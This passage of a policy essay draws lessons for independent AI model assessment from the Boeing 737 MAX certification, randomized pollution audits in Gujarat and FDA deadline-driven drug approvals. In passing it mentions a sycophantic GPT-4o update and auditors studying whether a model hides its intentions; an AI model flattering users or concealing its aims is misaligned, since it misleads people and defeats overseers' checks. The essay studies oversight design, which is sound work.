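- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
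- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed to the plan.
- In 2015 a representative asked whether one faulty sensor could set off MCAS. Boeing delivered the aircraft with that weakness anyway.

In many of these cases the rules did not require the representatives to tell the FAA, and they had reasons to keep quiet. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

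The FAA's own employees did not always do better. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour, once over a rudder cable on the 737 MAX and once over lightning protection on another aircraft. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 49% of respondents did not believe the agency would address safety concerns. A regulator that deals with the same large company for decades may start to treat the company's costs as its own.

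The committee's report, written by Democratic staff, is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA. Both have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee accepted that this might be true and treated it as evidence that the regulations were bad.

The case against delegation in general is weaker. The committee looked only at Boeing, although in 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, so heavy delegation can evidently coexist with an excellent safety record. The failure on the 737 MAX was more specific, in that people inside Boeing knew about a danger and were not required to tell the regulator.

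This applies directly to AI, where developers hold almost all the important knowledge. An outside pilot might have flown the 737 MAX for weeks without discovering the problem, unless someone had suggested simulating a failed sensor. Likewise, an embedded assessor may not think to ask about a failure that the developer's staff already know about. The committee argued for a duty to disclose test results like the one from 2012. A similar duty for AI companies would help assessors more than letting them interview more employees.

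Boeing also benefited from a rule about what counts as a new aircraft. The FAA certified the 737 MAX as a variant of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967, so reviewers concentrated on what had changed. An international panel later warned that this approach can miss how a seemingly small change affects the whole aircraft and its crew. AI developers take the same risk when they exempt minor updates from a full review. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked harmless when tested separately.

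But the authority that the FAA delegated rested on detailed standards, built up over decades, and the legal power to refuse a certificate. An AI company's testers mostly apply the company's own rules and do not represent a regulator. The harm was also unusually easy to recognise, because two similar crashes close together pointed to a common cause. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash. If criminals use an AI model to plan an attack, investigators may never find out which model they used or whether it made a difference.

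### Gujarat: changing who picks and pays the auditor

Unlike accident investigations, experiments can show what would have happened under different rules. Economists ran one on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions, much as AI developers choose their outside testers.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, compared two groups of plants over two years. The control group kept the old system. For the other group, the researchers made three changes:

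1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool of money.
3. They had someone else repeat a random selection of the auditors' measurements, which they called backchecks.

Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors under the reformed system reported more truthfully and wrongly passed far fewer plants. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Harvard Business School's summary for managers, puts the difference in falsely favourable reports at 80%. The plants whose auditors had become more honest also improved their performance over time.

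This is the strongest evidence in any of the four fields that an auditor's independence matters. The researchers had a comparison group and used the backchecks to find out what the auditors should have reported. However, they made the three changes together, so the overall result doesn't show how much each contributed. Assigning auditors to plants at random may have mattered because an auditor no longer needed to please a plant to get its business next year, and the backchecks may have mattered because auditors could get caught misreporting.

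Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its current assessment, but it still depends on OpenAI to invite it back. An AI version of the Gujarat reform would have developers pay into a common fund and another body decide who tests each model.

Random assignment needs a large supply of auditors who can replace one another. Many people can learn to measure smoke from a chimney, but very few can study whether a model is hiding its intentions. Those few specialise in different methods, so random assignment could easily send the wrong expert. The auditors in Gujarat also needed much less inside information than AI auditors do, because the pollution left the plant whether or not the owner cooperated.

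Backchecks would be easier to adopt. A second organisation could repeat a random sample of the first one's tests on the same version of a model and publish any large differences. This would work for tests with a score, but not well for judgements such as whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, because two careful, honest reviewers could disagree. Gujarat's auditors did not face this problem because the state had a legal limit on emissions, so a report was either right or wrong about whether a plant complied.

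The auditors tended to report results just under the limit. If many AI models likewise scored just below the level that would require stronger safeguards, outsiders would have good reason to be suspicious. They could check for this pattern only if developers published both the scores and the levels.

### Drug approvals: independent reviewers have deadlines too

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to what supporters of AI licensing want. A company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and the FDA's reviewers gain nothing from the sales. But the reviewers work to deadlines. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported in 2008 that the agency promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times had fallen from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

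Faster decisions help patients who need the drugs. Critics were more worried about the FDA's funding, since the same legislation made the agency depend on fees from the companies it reviewed. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes how Daniel Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker investigated the effect on safety. They used the approval times of all the new active substances the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004 to study how the pattern of approvals changed once there were deadlines.

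The FDA approved many drugs just before the deadline, Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008). Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had a four- to five-fold higher rate of later withdrawals or serious safety warnings than drugs approved earlier or after the deadline, according to Relias Media's *News Briefs*. The painkiller Vioxx, which left the market in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes, was approved at the deadline.

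Drugs approved after the deadline caused less trouble than those approved just before it. This is some evidence that rushing contributed to the problems. If the only cause were that difficult drugs take longer to review and cause more trouble later, drugs approved after the deadline should have been at least as troublesome. Difficulty could still be the explanation, though, because the FDA may have used the extra months to get better data on the difficult drugs.

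FDA staff disputed the analysis in a letter to the journal that published it, and Carpenter and his co-authors maintained their conclusion. Drugs are rarely withdrawn for safety reasons, so a few cases can change the estimate a lot. The four- to five-fold figure comes from the original publication and is best treated as approximate. The study was also observational, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Gujarat experiment.

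In the model, a deadline gives an independent reviewer its own reason to avoid delay. The FDA misses its target when it takes another month, even though it loses no sales. A government office that tested AI models would have the same problem if Congress gave it a fixed period and judged it by how often it finished on time. The problem would be worse if the period began before the developer had delivered the final version of the AI model.

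Carpenter and his co-authors recommended relying more on staff and less on deadlines, arguing in a passage quoted by Psychiatric Times that this would make reviews just as efficient without the added risk. This is good advice for AI too, but it is harder to follow because the FDA has a much larger pool of qualified people to recruit from.

The FDA also has advantages that money alone would not give an AI reviewer. Companies must submit trial results to it, and it judges a drug for a stated use against established standards of evidence. A general-purpose model has no single use, and American developers still choose what to show the government. A drug also stays the same after approval, whereas a developer may update a model within weeks.

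Nobody could yet repeat Carpenter's study for AI, because it depended on decades of dated approvals and a public record of which drugs later caused harm. Developers could start to build such a record by publishing the following for every major model: when testing of the final version began and ended, the planned launch date, and which serious problems appeared after release.
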